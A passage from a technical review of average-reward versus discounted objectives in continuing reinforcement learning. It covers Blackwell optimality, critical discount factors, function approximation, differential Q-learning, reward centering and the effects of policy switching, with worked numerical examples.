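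Their opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route is almost certain to be destroyed eventually, after which it earns nothing.

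The example is a good argument against ranking routes by the expected reward of one trip, but not against average reward as defined above, which already favours the safe route, with 4 points per step against 0. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two kinds of average agree in the long run for a finite MDP under a fixed unichain policy, except when the policy moves in a strict cycle. The direct route meets this condition because "destroyed" is its only recurring state, so both averages end at 0.

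Average reward may be too cautious here. The robot can make two direct trips in the time one safe trip takes, and the direct route has the higher expected total until about step 1,900. If the chance of destruction were one in a billion per trip, the robot would last a billion trips on average, far longer than any owner would keep it, but the direct route's long-run average would still be 0. Under average reward, a repeated irreversible risk outweighs any benefit, however small the risk.

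Baumann and colleagues' main example, a betting game, is a stronger objection to taking expectations. An agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25, but three of the four are losses. A typical run shrinks by about 5% per round, since one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds. In the paper's simulation of ten agents that staked everything, all ended close to 0. If an agent staked a quarter of its wealth each time, a typical run would grow by about 0.6% per round.

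Average-reward methods would not help, according to Baumann and colleagues, because they still take an expectation, so the agent would stake everything. However, the standard theory does not cover this game. The reward depends on accumulated wealth, which has no upper limit, so no finite MDP can represent the game. The paper reviews three fixes that direct the agent towards the growth rate of a single run. All three did better than standard training on the game, but researchers have so far tried them only on fairly simple tasks.

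In a finite MDP under a fixed policy, the two averages differ because chance determines which group of recurring states the agent enters. Even when the agent always enters the same group, an average omits variation in reward within a run. For example, a controller that earns 1.75 at every step has the same average as one that earns 2 on three quarters of steps and 1 on the rest. Rojas and Lee's algorithms therefore estimate the whole long-run distribution of one-step rewards, and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) proposes objectives for continually learning agents that account for this variation.

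### Why no finite stretch counts

Suppose two runs have the same rewards except during the first N steps, where they differ by at most R per step. Their averages over n steps then differ by at most NR/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. A bad start of any finite length, whether an hour or a century, therefore has no effect on the long-run average. For this reason, Boone and Tuynman say the average is often "too asymptotic".

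For some purposes this is an advantage, because an agent in a communicating MDP can spend a long time learning, make many mistakes and still reach the best possible average. But the same property gives an agent no reason to finish preparing. Suppose an agent can prepare for as long as it likes, earning 0 per step. If it starts work after k ≥ 1 steps, it earns 1 − 1/k per step forever and cannot go back to preparing.

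| Steps of preparation (k) | Average reward | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 4.86 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 4.92 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 4.72 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 3.14 | 81.4 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 2.85 | 81.4 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0003 | 36.2 |

No number of preparation steps k is best under average reward. One more step always raises the average, and the delay doesn't lower it. An agent that keeps adding a step for this reason prepares forever and earns 0, the worst possible result.

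Discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards, so preparing for k steps is worth γᵏ(1 − 1/k)/(1−γ). Going from k to k + 1 increases this value exactly when k² is less than the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the best k is close to the square root of that horizon. The best k is 4 for γ = 0.9, 10 or 11 (an exact tie) for γ = 0.99, and 32 for γ = 0.999. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single plan is best for every γ close to 1.

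The example depends on two features. First, the state has to record k, so there are infinitely many states, and the guarantee that a finite MDP has an optimal stationary policy does not apply. Second, the agent cannot return to preparing once it starts work. If it could alternate, it could work for k steps at each level k and then prepare for one more step. Preparation would take up a shrinking share of its time, and its average reward would approach 1.

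### Bias optimality and Blackwell optimality

Suppose preparation stops helping after 50 steps. There are now finitely many states, and the highest average reward is 0.98, achieved by preparing for 50 steps and then working. But some pointless delays still don't lower the average. A policy that reaches level 50 and then starts work with a probability of only 10% at each step also averages 0.98, although it wastes an expected nine extra steps.

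Bias optimality removes this kind of waste by choosing the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. The hesitant policy's bias is lower by 9 × 0.98 = 8.82, so this rule excludes it. Because the rule only breaks ties in gain, no amount of early reward can compensate for a slightly lower gain. It also cannot help in the unlimited version of the task, where no policy has the highest gain.

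Some ties remain even after comparing biases. For example, a reward of 3 now and 0 at the next step gives the same total as 0 now and 3 at the next step. Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, breaks these ties. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In this example, any discount factor below 1 favours receiving the 3 earlier.

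The connection with gain and bias comes from writing the discounted value of a fixed policy as a series:

v_π(s) = r̄_π(s)/(1−γ) + h_π(s) + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1

For the cooling policy with γ = 0.99, the value of a cool room is 175.62, and the first two terms add up to 175.625. When γ is close enough to 1, the gain term outweighs all the others. Policies with equal gains are then compared by their biases, and those with equal biases by later terms. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) describes this ordering and cites an older result that, with n states, comparing the first n terms is enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

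Every finite MDP has such a policy, whether or not it is communicating. The proof has four steps.

1. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and for each γ at least one of them is optimal from every state.
2. The Bellman equations are linear, so the value of each policy in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
3. The difference between two such ratios is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
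4. There is therefore a last value of γ below 1 at which any two policies change order. A policy that is optimal just above that value remains optimal all the way up to 1.

The critical discount factor is the smallest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) named it the "Blackwell discount factor" and emphasised that it is useful in practice because any method that solves the discounted problem above this value also maximises average reward. A policy can maximise average reward without being discounted-optimal for any γ near 1, as the hesitant policy above does.

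*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies Blackwell optimality in its result about short answers. The paper defines it relative to a restricted class of policies, so changing the class can change which policies are optimal even when the task stays the same.

### Why the critical discount factor is unknown in advance

In the two-choice task with five-step loops, the critical factor is about 0.841. In the preparation task with a limit of 50 steps, it is 1 − 1/49², or about 0.9996. Both calculations require knowledge of the rewards and delays, which a learning agent does not have at the start.

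*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a family of tasks in which the agent can stay with a distraction that gives a small reward r_d at every step, or travel for D steps to a place that gives a larger reward R_max at every step. Travelling is better only if the discount factor γ is above (r_d/R_max)^(1/D). If the larger reward is twice the smaller, this threshold is 0.933 for a journey of 10 steps, 0.9931 for 100 and 0.9993 for 1,000. For any fixed γ below 1, the agent will stay with the distraction forever if the journey is long enough.

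Naik and colleagues relate the critical factor to the longest mixing time in the MDP, where a policy's mixing time is how long it takes to approach its long-run state distribution. They add that setting γ extremely high to be safe is impractical, because most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

Good estimates of the environment may not be enough either. Boone and Tuynman point out that the critical factor is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the MDP can change it greatly. In a simplified version of one of their examples, plan A earns 3 at the first step and 2 at every later step, while plan B earns 0 at the first step and 2 + θ at every later step. If θ is positive, B has the higher average, and the critical factor is 3/(3 + θ), which is 0.9967 for θ = 0.01 and 0.9997 for θ = 0.001. If θ is exactly 0, A is better for every γ, and the critical factor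 drops to 0. An agent that estimates θ as "about zero" therefore knows almost nothing about which γ it needs.

Mathematicians can still bound the critical factor if they limit how fine such differences may be. The usual assumptions are that the MDP has n states, that all rewards are whole numbers of size at most W, and that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. For MDPs without chance, Gaubert and colleagues prove that the critical factor is at most

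1 − 1/(24W × C(2n, n))

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The two-choice task has nine states and W = 2, so the bound allows an effective horizon of about 2.3 million steps, when a little over 6 are enough. With five-minute steps, this is the difference between 22 years and half an hour. For large n and small rewards, other bounds in the paper are much better, but Gaubert and colleagues concede that all of them are still very close to 1.

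A designer who needs the highest average but not the tie-breaking can use a shorter horizon. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 8Wn³ steps are enough when no chance is involved. For the two-choice task, this is 11,664 steps, or about 40 days.

Some of the pessimism is unavoidable, because in some examples with random transitions, reviewed by Allamigeon and colleagues, the required horizon grows like 2^(n/3), doubling with every three extra states. Their paper improves both the upper and lower bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For deterministic MDPs, a gap remains between the worst known examples and the best guarantee. An ordinary cooling task may need a far shorter horizon than these worst cases, but the bounds can't be used to tell which kind of task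 an agent faces.

If the MDP is known, one can compute a Blackwell optimal policy without choosing a γ. *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) gives the first algorithm for deterministic MDPs whose number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, and the first subexponential-time algorithm for general MDPs.

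Boone and Tuynman give a learning algorithm for unknown communicating MDPs that estimates rewards and transitions from random exploration. It treats policies with nearly equal estimated gains as tied and compares their biases, tightening the threshold for a tie as data accumulate. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy goes to zero, even when the goal is a Blackwell-optimal policy. In the example with plans A and B, it would eventually settle on A if θ were exactly 0.

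Knowing when to stop searching is harder. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after a finite time with a chosen level of confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the average-reward optimality equations, which are the Bellman equations with the best action in each state. The same condition applies whether the aim is the highest gain, the highest bias or Blackwell optimality. When θ is 0, no finite amount of data can rule out a very small positive θ, so an agent may already be following the best policy and never have enough evidence to stop searching.

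## When the best policy cannot be represented

The guarantee that an optimal stationary policy exists is of little use to an agent that cannot represent that policy. Under function approximation, an agent represents its policy or value estimates with a compact formula instead of a table with an entry for every state. When that formula is a neural network with far fewer parameters than the task has states, a change that improves behaviour in one state also alters behaviour in others.

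A minimal example has two states, A and B, that look identical to the agent. Action x earns 1 in A and moves the agent to B. Action y earns 1 in B and moves it to A. The wrong action earns 0 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that could tell the states apart would earn 1 at every step. This agent cannot, so its only stationary policies choose x with some fixed probability p and y otherwise. In the long run, it spends a share 1−p of its time in A and p in B, so its average reward is 2p(1−p). The table gives this average and the discounted values for γ = 0.5.

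| Probability of x | Discounted value from A | Discounted value from B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Average reward is highest at p = 0.5. With discounting, the best p depends on the starting state and is 0.75 from A and 0.25 from B.

### The partial-order argument

Naik and colleagues use cases like this to argue that discounted reinforcement learning with function approximation is not an optimisation problem in continuing tasks. Their argument has six steps.

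1. An optimisation problem consists of a set of options and a function that gives each option a number.
2. The usual definition of discounted optimality gives a policy no such number. It calls a policy optimal if its value is at least as high as every other policy's value in every state.
3. This comparison produces only a partial order. If one policy is better in some states and worse in others, neither ranks above the other.
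4. The gaps in the order do no harm if the agent can represent every policy, because one policy then has the highest value in all states at once.
5. With function approximation, that policy is usually unavailable.
6. Among the available policies, there is generally none that does at least as well as all the others in every state. "The best representable policy" therefore has no definite meaning.

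In the example, the best policy is to choose x in A and y in B, which has a value of 2 from both states, but the agent cannot represent it. The order still ranks some policies that the agent can represent. For instance, p = 0.5 is better than always choosing x because it is equally good from A and better from B. But the order does not rank p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 against one another.

In *Demystifying Discounting*, a lecture on the same argument, Naik (2024) explains why learners with a full table can ignore the gaps. They can start from any policy and improve it step by step until they reach the best one. This process relies on the policy improvement theorem, which does not hold with function approximation.

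Step 6 is a claim about typical cases. Naik and colleagues cite examples from 1994 but give no proof, and a restricted set of policies may happen to contain one that is best everywhere. A more serious objection applies to step 2, because a designer can define discounted optimality differently.

### Turning many values into one

An alternative is to give each state a weight μ(s) and score a policy by the weighted average of its values, Σ μ(s) v_π(s). We can then compare any two policies by their scores, and the weights determine which states matter most when the agent cannot do its best in all of them.

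One could put all the weight on the agent's starting states. If the agent starts in A, the best policy in the example is p = 0.75, and the problem is well defined. The title of the 2019 paper is therefore too strong if read as a claim about every discounted objective. Naik and colleagues reject start-state weights because these give too much importance to the beginning of an endless run, and the agent may never return to those states. They set aside other fixed weights as an extension of the usual framework, since someone would have to give the agent the weights.

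These reasons concern what the owner of a long-running system is likely to want. They do not apply to an owner who prefers early rewards, or to a system that may soon shut down. Other owners can lose considerable reward, since p = 0.75 has an average reward of 0.375 when 0.5 is available.

Naik and colleagues prefer to weight each state by how often the agent visits it, which means using the long-run state distribution d_π. The discount factor then has no effect on the ranking. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, derive this result line by line:

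1. Let J be the weighted average Σ d_π(s) v_π(s). Use the Bellman equation to replace each value with the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
2. The immediate rewards, weighted by d_π, add up to the average reward r̄_π.
3. If the agent's state has the distribution d_π now, it has the same distribution one step later. The weighted average of the next state's value is therefore J again.
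4. So J = r̄_π + γJ, which gives

Σ_s d_π(s) v_π(s) = r̄_π/(1−γ)

For p = 0.75, the left side is 0.25 × 1.125 + 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.75, and the right side is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so changing γ rescales all the scores without changing their order. According to Naik and colleagues, the same holds for any weights on delay that do not depend on the state and have a finite sum. This fails for hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights have an infinite sum.

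A discounted algorithm does not necessarily maximise average reward. Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state. Xu and colleagues point out that the weights d_π also change with the policy, and a state-by-state comparison does not account for this change. In the two-choice task with γ = 0.8, always going left has a higher value than always going right in every state, including the states on the right loop. But an agent that always goes left never visits the right loop, and the values in the five states it does visit average 1.0. An agent that always goes right passes through states whose values rise from 1.22 to 2.97 just before it collects the +2, and these values average 2.0.

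### A world without a long-run distribution

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the identity assumes a long-run state distribution, d_π. They consider an agent in a world far larger than itself, which nobody can reset and in which the agent never returns to exactly the same state. Such a world may have no d_π, so they suggest discounting might matter in continuing problems after all. They also criticise average reward, because a high average may only reflect luck if the world is not communicating.

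The objection also applies to an agent that keeps changing its policy in an ordinary finite MDP, because d_π describes a fixed policy. But part of the identity still holds for any endless stream of bounded rewards. For each step, consider the discounted sum of the rewards actually received from that step on. The reward at step j has weight 1 in the sum that starts at j, weight γ in the sum that starts one step earlier, and so on back to the first step. These weights add up to nearly 1/(1−γ) unless j is small. Over a long run, the average of the discounted sums is therefore almost exactly the average reward divided by 1−γ, whether or not the policy or the world is changing.

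The discount factor matters again when the comparison involves rewards that the agent never received. Elelimy and colleagues propose a measure called deviation regret, which compares the agent's discounted reward with what a different policy would have earned from the same points in the agent's history. These hypothetical rewards do not form one continuous stream, so the discount factor no longer cancels out.

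### When updating beats every fixed policy

In the two-state example, an agent can do better than p = 0.5 by switching its policy between "always x" and "always y" after every step. If it starts in A with x, it earns 1 at every step. If it starts in B with x, it earns 0 and stays in B, where its next action, y, is the right choice, and it earns 1 from then on. Its long-run average is 1 in both cases, as high as if it could see the state.

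Each of the two policies has an average of 0 when the agent keeps it forever, so their separate averages do not determine the result of switching. The example is consistent with the classical theorem about fixed policies, because the agent cannot represent the fixed policy that the theorem guarantees.

If the agent had one bit of memory for its last action, "do the opposite of last time" would be a fixed policy with an average reward of 1. Without that bit, the agent can reliably alternate only if its learning rule changes the policy after each action.

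Updating helps only if the update rule suits the task. One plausible rule, repeating an action after a reward and switching after a 0, does no better here than choosing at random. Starting in A with x, an agent that follows it earns 1, 0, 1, 0, for an average of 0.5. Elelimy and colleagues argue more generally that an agent too small to store the value of every state may do best with estimates that change over time as it decides what to keep and discard.

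### Updates that follow no objective

A designer who accepts start-state weights still needs an algorithm that maximises the resulting score. Policy gradient methods describe the policy with adjustable parameters θ and repeatedly move θ in the direction that increases the objective fastest, which is the gradient. For the discounted objective from the start state, the gradient is

E[Σ_t γᵗ ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

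Here Q is the discounted value of taking an action and following the policy afterwards, and ψ is the change in θ that makes the action more likely. The factor γᵗ gives little weight to late steps. With γ = 0.99, the thousandth step has a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. Popular implementations leave out this factor but keep the discounting in Q.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, which they revised in October 2026, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example is an episode with two decisions, each with its own parameter. The agent earns 1 if it makes the right choice twice and 0 otherwise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the right choices, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be their rates of change as the parameters increase. The update without γᵗ is then

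- γp₁′p₂ for the parameter of the first decision
- p₁p₂′ for the parameter of the second

If these were the slopes of one smooth function, the derivative of the first slope with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of the second slope with respect to the first. These derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1. Restoring the missing factor makes both equal to γp₁′p₂′.

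An update can be useful without being a gradient, so Nota and Thomas also examine which policies the common update produces. In another of their examples, the agent must use the same action probabilities in every state, which is an extreme form of function approximation. Action 1 earns +1 in the first state and −2 in the second, then leads to a reward of +100. Action 2 earns −1 in the first state and +2 in the second, then leads to −100. With γ = 0, the true discounted objective counts only the first reward and favours action 1, as does the undiscounted total. The common update also counts the immediate rewards in the second state, where action 2 earns 4 more than action 1. This outweighs the 2 less that it earns in the first state, so the agent ends up always choosing action 2, the worst policy under both objectives. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 and above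 if the task is long enough.

The theorem applies to episodic tasks with exact values and data from the current policy. The update can still be a gradient in particular MDPs, and the theorem does not show that complete algorithms fail. All eight policy gradient algorithms in the software library that Nota and Thomas reviewed omit γᵗ, but several also differ from the theorem's update in other ways, such as by learning from stored data. Only one of the eight original papers pointed out the omission. These methods often work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of undiscounted reward, an objective that is probably closer to what most users of the update want.

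### Learning from differences to the average

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduce an algorithm that aims at average reward directly. Differential Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and one estimate R̄ of the highest achievable average reward. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward R and reaches s′, the algorithm makes three calculations:

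1. It computes the error δ = R − R̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions in s′.
2. It adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is a small step size.
3. It adds ηαδ to R̄, where η is a positive constant.

Ordinary discounted Q-learning uses the error R + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a). The new version drops γ and subtracts R̄ from the reward, so it estimates bias instead of a discounted total. The third calculation uses δ instead of averaging the rewards because a learning agent sometimes tries actions it estimates to be worse. A plain average would measure the agent's performance while it experiments, but the algorithm needs the best policy's average reward.

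Wan and colleagues prove that, in a communicating MDP, R̄ converges to the highest average reward and the agent's preferred policy achieves it. The proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state, with no action tried far less often than the others, and that the step sizes shrink appropriately. It also assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it does not cover function approximation, where average reward has its clearest advantage as an objective.

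They tested the algorithm on a queue for ten servers, in which customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 and the agent accepts or rejects whoever is first in line. In 30 runs of 80,000 steps, the average reward typically rose from about 2.2, which accepting everyone would earn, to about 2.6. The optimum was close to 2.7, and the agent was still choosing at random 10% of the time. An older method, RVI Q-learning, replaces R̄ with the estimated value of one reference state and action. It did well when the reference was a good one but badly when the reference rarely occurred. Xu and colleagues also found that results varied greatly with the choice of reference state, over 30 runs with a neural network that scheduled updates from eight sensors to 24 users.

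### Reward centering

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to discounted algorithms. The method keeps γ but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes the gain term, r̄/(1−γ), from the discounted values. In the paper's example, a policy moves around a loop of three states and earns 3 on one of the three steps, so the average reward is 1.

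| γ | Ordinary values | Centred values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

With γ = 0.99, an uncentered learner has to find differences of about 1 between values of about 100, so a 1% error can hide them. On the server queue with γ = 0.999, the typical size of the learned values was 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse at high γ, but the centered version did not. Adding 8 to every reward does not change which policy is best in a continuing task, but it substantially changed how well the ordinary algorithm learned. Centering protected the agent against this kind of constant shift.

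Subtracting a constant lowers every discounted value by the same amount, so centering does not change which policy has the highest discounted value. An agent with γ = 0.8 in the two-choice task would still go left. But centering lets designers raise γ past the critical discount factor with less risk of unstable learning. Naik and colleagues also suggest that an agent could change γ during its lifetime, since it can calculate the new gain term from R̄ instead of relearning it. They warn against using the method in episodic tasks. If an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, centering makes every reward 0, so reaching the goal sooner no longer improves the agent's return.

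### Tests on continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran the largest of the recent tests, in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They converted simulated robots and Atari games into 21 continuing tasks and gave each algorithm ten runs of 3 million or 5 million steps. Centering improved every algorithm they tried, significantly in many tasks and without loss in the others. Long-run performance still fell as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering. The stability that Naik and colleagues observed on small tasks only partly held on these larger ones, so designers still have to tune γ.

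A bigger problem was the lack of resets in five robot tasks, where the agent had to carry on from whatever position it had reached. When Wan and colleagues added rare random resets to a swimming task, the final reward rate improved by 1,384% for the algorithm SAC and by 9% for PPO. One cause was how the swimmer's angle was represented. The angle could grow without limit and drifted to −50 radians in the first million steps of a typical run, so the network kept receiving unfamiliar inputs, even though a full turn makes no physical difference. Expressing the angle within a single turn, with the same objective and physics, improved SAC by 1,027% without any resets.

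*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of SAC that maximises average reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. On six robot tasks, with 20 random seeds each, this version learned faster and reached higher final scores than three earlier average-reward algorithms. Ordinary SAC, run with 30 seeds on the swimming task, did poorly at the default γ of 0.99 and well only after careful tuning. This supports the case for an objective without γ, but the main comparison is among average-reward methods, and it measures total reward in ten evaluation episodes rather than over one long run.

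The choice of score can reverse a result. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) compares ordinary SAC with a continuing version that subtracts the average reward, on a simulated hopping robot for 1 million steps. The continuing version had a higher average reward in most runs but a much lower total reward per episode, below 1,000. Wan and colleagues found a likely explanation in similar tasks, where agents trained on the continuing version accept more falls and resets in exchange for faster reward between them. An owner who has to pick the robot up may prefer the agent trained with ordinary SAC, unless the reward includes a realistic penalty for each fall.

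These tests were all short by the standards of a deployed system. Elelimy and colleagues ran PPO for 50 million steps on a swimming task without resets. With all ten random seeds, the agent learned for a while and then lost the ability to swim within the first 20 million steps. Networks saved earlier in the same runs would almost always have earned more reward from that point on. These agents would have done better to stop updating, unlike the agent in the two-state example, where changing the policy beat every fixed policy the agent could represent.

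## When the policy changes before its long-run behaviour appears

In the two-state example of the previous section, two policies each had an average reward of 0, but alternating between them gave an average of 1. Switching can also lower the average reward. Suppose an agent can be in room L or room R. It earns 1 for staying where it is and 0 for moving to the other room. Under the policy "left", the agent goes to L if necessary and then stays there. Under the policy "right", it does the same with R. Each policy has an average reward of 1 if the agent follows it forever, which is the highest possible.

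Now suppose the agent switches between the two policies every k steps. The first step after each switch is a move, which earns 0, and the remaining k − 1 steps earn 1. The average reward is therefore 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for k = 10, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 1, when the agent moves at every step. So the averages of the separate policies give no upper or lower bound on the average of a sequence of them, beyond the range of the rewards.

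A sensible-looking learning rule can produce this kind of switching. Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* describes two states that each have a loop with a reward of 1/2 per step, and no reward for crossing between them. The agent always heads for the loop whose reward could plausibly be higher, and it allows a wider margin above the observed reward for the loop it has tried less. After two turns of one loop, the other looks more promising, so every third step is a crossing. The average reward is at most 1/3 per step instead of 1/2, and after a million steps the agent has collected about 167,000 less reward than it would have by staying in one loop.

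### Switching rarely or changing slightly

How long an agent must keep a policy before its long-run behaviour appears depends on the mixing time. In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) assume a mixing time τ such that, under every policy, each step multiplies the difference between any two state distributions by at most e^(−1/τ). The difference is the sum over states of the absolute gaps in probability, so it is never more than 2. After t steps of the same policy, the agent's state distribution is therefore within 2e^(−t/τ) of the policy's long-run distribution. With τ = 100, this bound is 0.74 after 100 steps and 0.013 after 500.

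If rewards lie between 0 and 1, adding up these gaps shows that a policy's expected total reward differs from its long-run average times the number of steps by at most about 2τ. If the agent keeps a policy for k steps, its expected reward per step is therefore within about 2τ/k of its long-run average. Suppose a cooled building has a τ of one day, or 288 five-minute steps. The bound is then 0.07 per step for a policy kept for a month, but 48 per step for one kept for an hour, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 1.

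An agent can also change its policy at every step if each change is small enough. Let ε be the largest change in any state's action probabilities from one step to the next, summed over actions.

1. Changing the action probabilities by ε changes the distribution of the next state by at most ε.
2. The effect builds up over later steps while mixing wears it away, so the long-run distributions of two successive policies differ by at most about τε.
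3. The agent's actual distribution follows this moving target. Each step closes about 1/τ of the gap, and the target moves by up to τε, so the gap settles at about τ²ε or less.

With τ = 100 and ε = 0.000001, the gap is at most about 0.01. Even-Dar and colleagues prove a lemma for changing policies, and *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) restates it alongside the simpler one for a fixed policy. Because the bound grows with the square of τ, a building that takes ten times as long to settle needs policy changes a hundred times smaller to keep the same bound.

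### When the running average never settles

The long-run average reward may not exist even when the policy rarely switches. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step under one policy and 0 under another, and alternates between them in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps. Its running average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it never converges.

| Steps so far | Latest block | Running average |
|---|---|---|
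| 1 | ones | 1 |
| 3 | zeros | 0.333 |
| 7 | ones | 0.714 |
| 15 | zeros | 0.333 |
| 31 | ones | 0.677 |
| 63 | zeros | 0.333 |

Each block is one step longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so it is always long enough to move the running average. The average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3, so the limit that defines average reward does not exist. The agent changes policy only 19 times in the first million steps, so reward lost in switching between policies does not cause the swings.

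*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases with the limit inferior (lim inf), the lowest value to which the running average keeps returning, which it describes as a kind of worst-case average. In the example, the limit inferior is 1/3 and its optimistic counterpart, the limit superior, is 2/3. The choice between them can change which agent ranks higher. An agent that steadily earns 0.4 ranks above the block-switching agent under the limit inferior but below it under the limit superior.

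The lim inf of the running average reward exists for any stream of bounded rewards, so every learning agent has a score. It suits an owner who does not know when the run will end, because from some point on the running average never falls noticeably below it.

### Estimates that lag behind the policy

Learning algorithms usually keep a running estimate of the average reward, which reflects the recent past. The simplest version moves a fraction β of the way towards each new reward. In an earlier section, running the fans harder in cool rooms raised the cooling policy's average from 1.75 to about 1.844. With β = 0.001, the estimate needs about 2,300 steps, or eight days, to close 90% of this gap. At the start of that period, the agent overrates each step by 0.094, nearly as much as the benefit of 0.1 that made the change worthwhile. This error makes the agent's current behaviour look better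 relative to the actions it is not trying. A larger β shortens the delay but makes the estimate noisier.

Value estimates also lag behind policy changes, because most algorithms update the value of a state using their current estimate for the next state, which may come from an older policy. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, call this error staleness. In the two-room example, being in R is worth 1 less than being in L under the policy "left" and 1 more under "right". An agent that has just switched to "right" but still uses the old values gets the sign of this difference wrong.

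Actor-critic methods store the policy (the actor) separately from the value estimates (the critic). Convergence proofs for these methods commonly have the actor change more and more slowly relative to the critic. For example, the actor's step size might be 1/n after n updates and the critic's 1/n^0.6, so after 100,000 updates the actor's step size is 100 times smaller than the critic's. The policy is then almost fixed relative to the critic's updates, so results about fixed policies apply approximately, and the critic's estimates are nearly up to date when they are used to update the actor. But both step sizes shrink to zero, so the proofs describe an agent that gradually stops learning, which is a poor model of one that must keep up with a changing building.

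Another method is to hold the policy fixed for a while. *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, by Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, does this in a controller for heating, ventilation and humidity. The controller follows one policy for at least a minimum number of steps, continues until the building returns to a chosen set of states, and then applies the policy change it has accumulated. It also adjusts the relative weights of its objectives, such as comfort and energy use, but more slowly than it changes the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to the current weights.

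Arda and Eryilmaz prove that, for a broad family of updates using exact average-reward values, no update lowers the long-run average reward, however large the step, if every policy eventually visits every state. In this setting, Riemer and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they argue that the standard improvement step guarantees progress only in the temporary part of a policy's value, not in the long-run part. Caution is needed because the agent has to estimate these values.

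Good estimates need many samples when mixing is slow. Arda and Eryilmaz show that, for a critic with a separate entry for each state and action and a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples grows with |S|·t³ + |S||A|·t², where t is the mixing time and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Doubling the mixing time multiplies the data needed by between four and eight. A matching lower bound shows that no critic can do much better in general. Their guarantee is for the last policy in the sequence, so it does not count the reward lost during learning.

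### Regret against the best fixed policy

Regret does count that loss. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define a learner's regret after T steps as T times the highest achievable average reward, minus the rewards the learner actually received. The definition does not require any of the learner's policies to reach its long-run behaviour. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches the highest achievable one. In the two-room example, an agent that switches every k steps has a regret of about T/k, so its average reward stays about 1/k below the highest achievable one.

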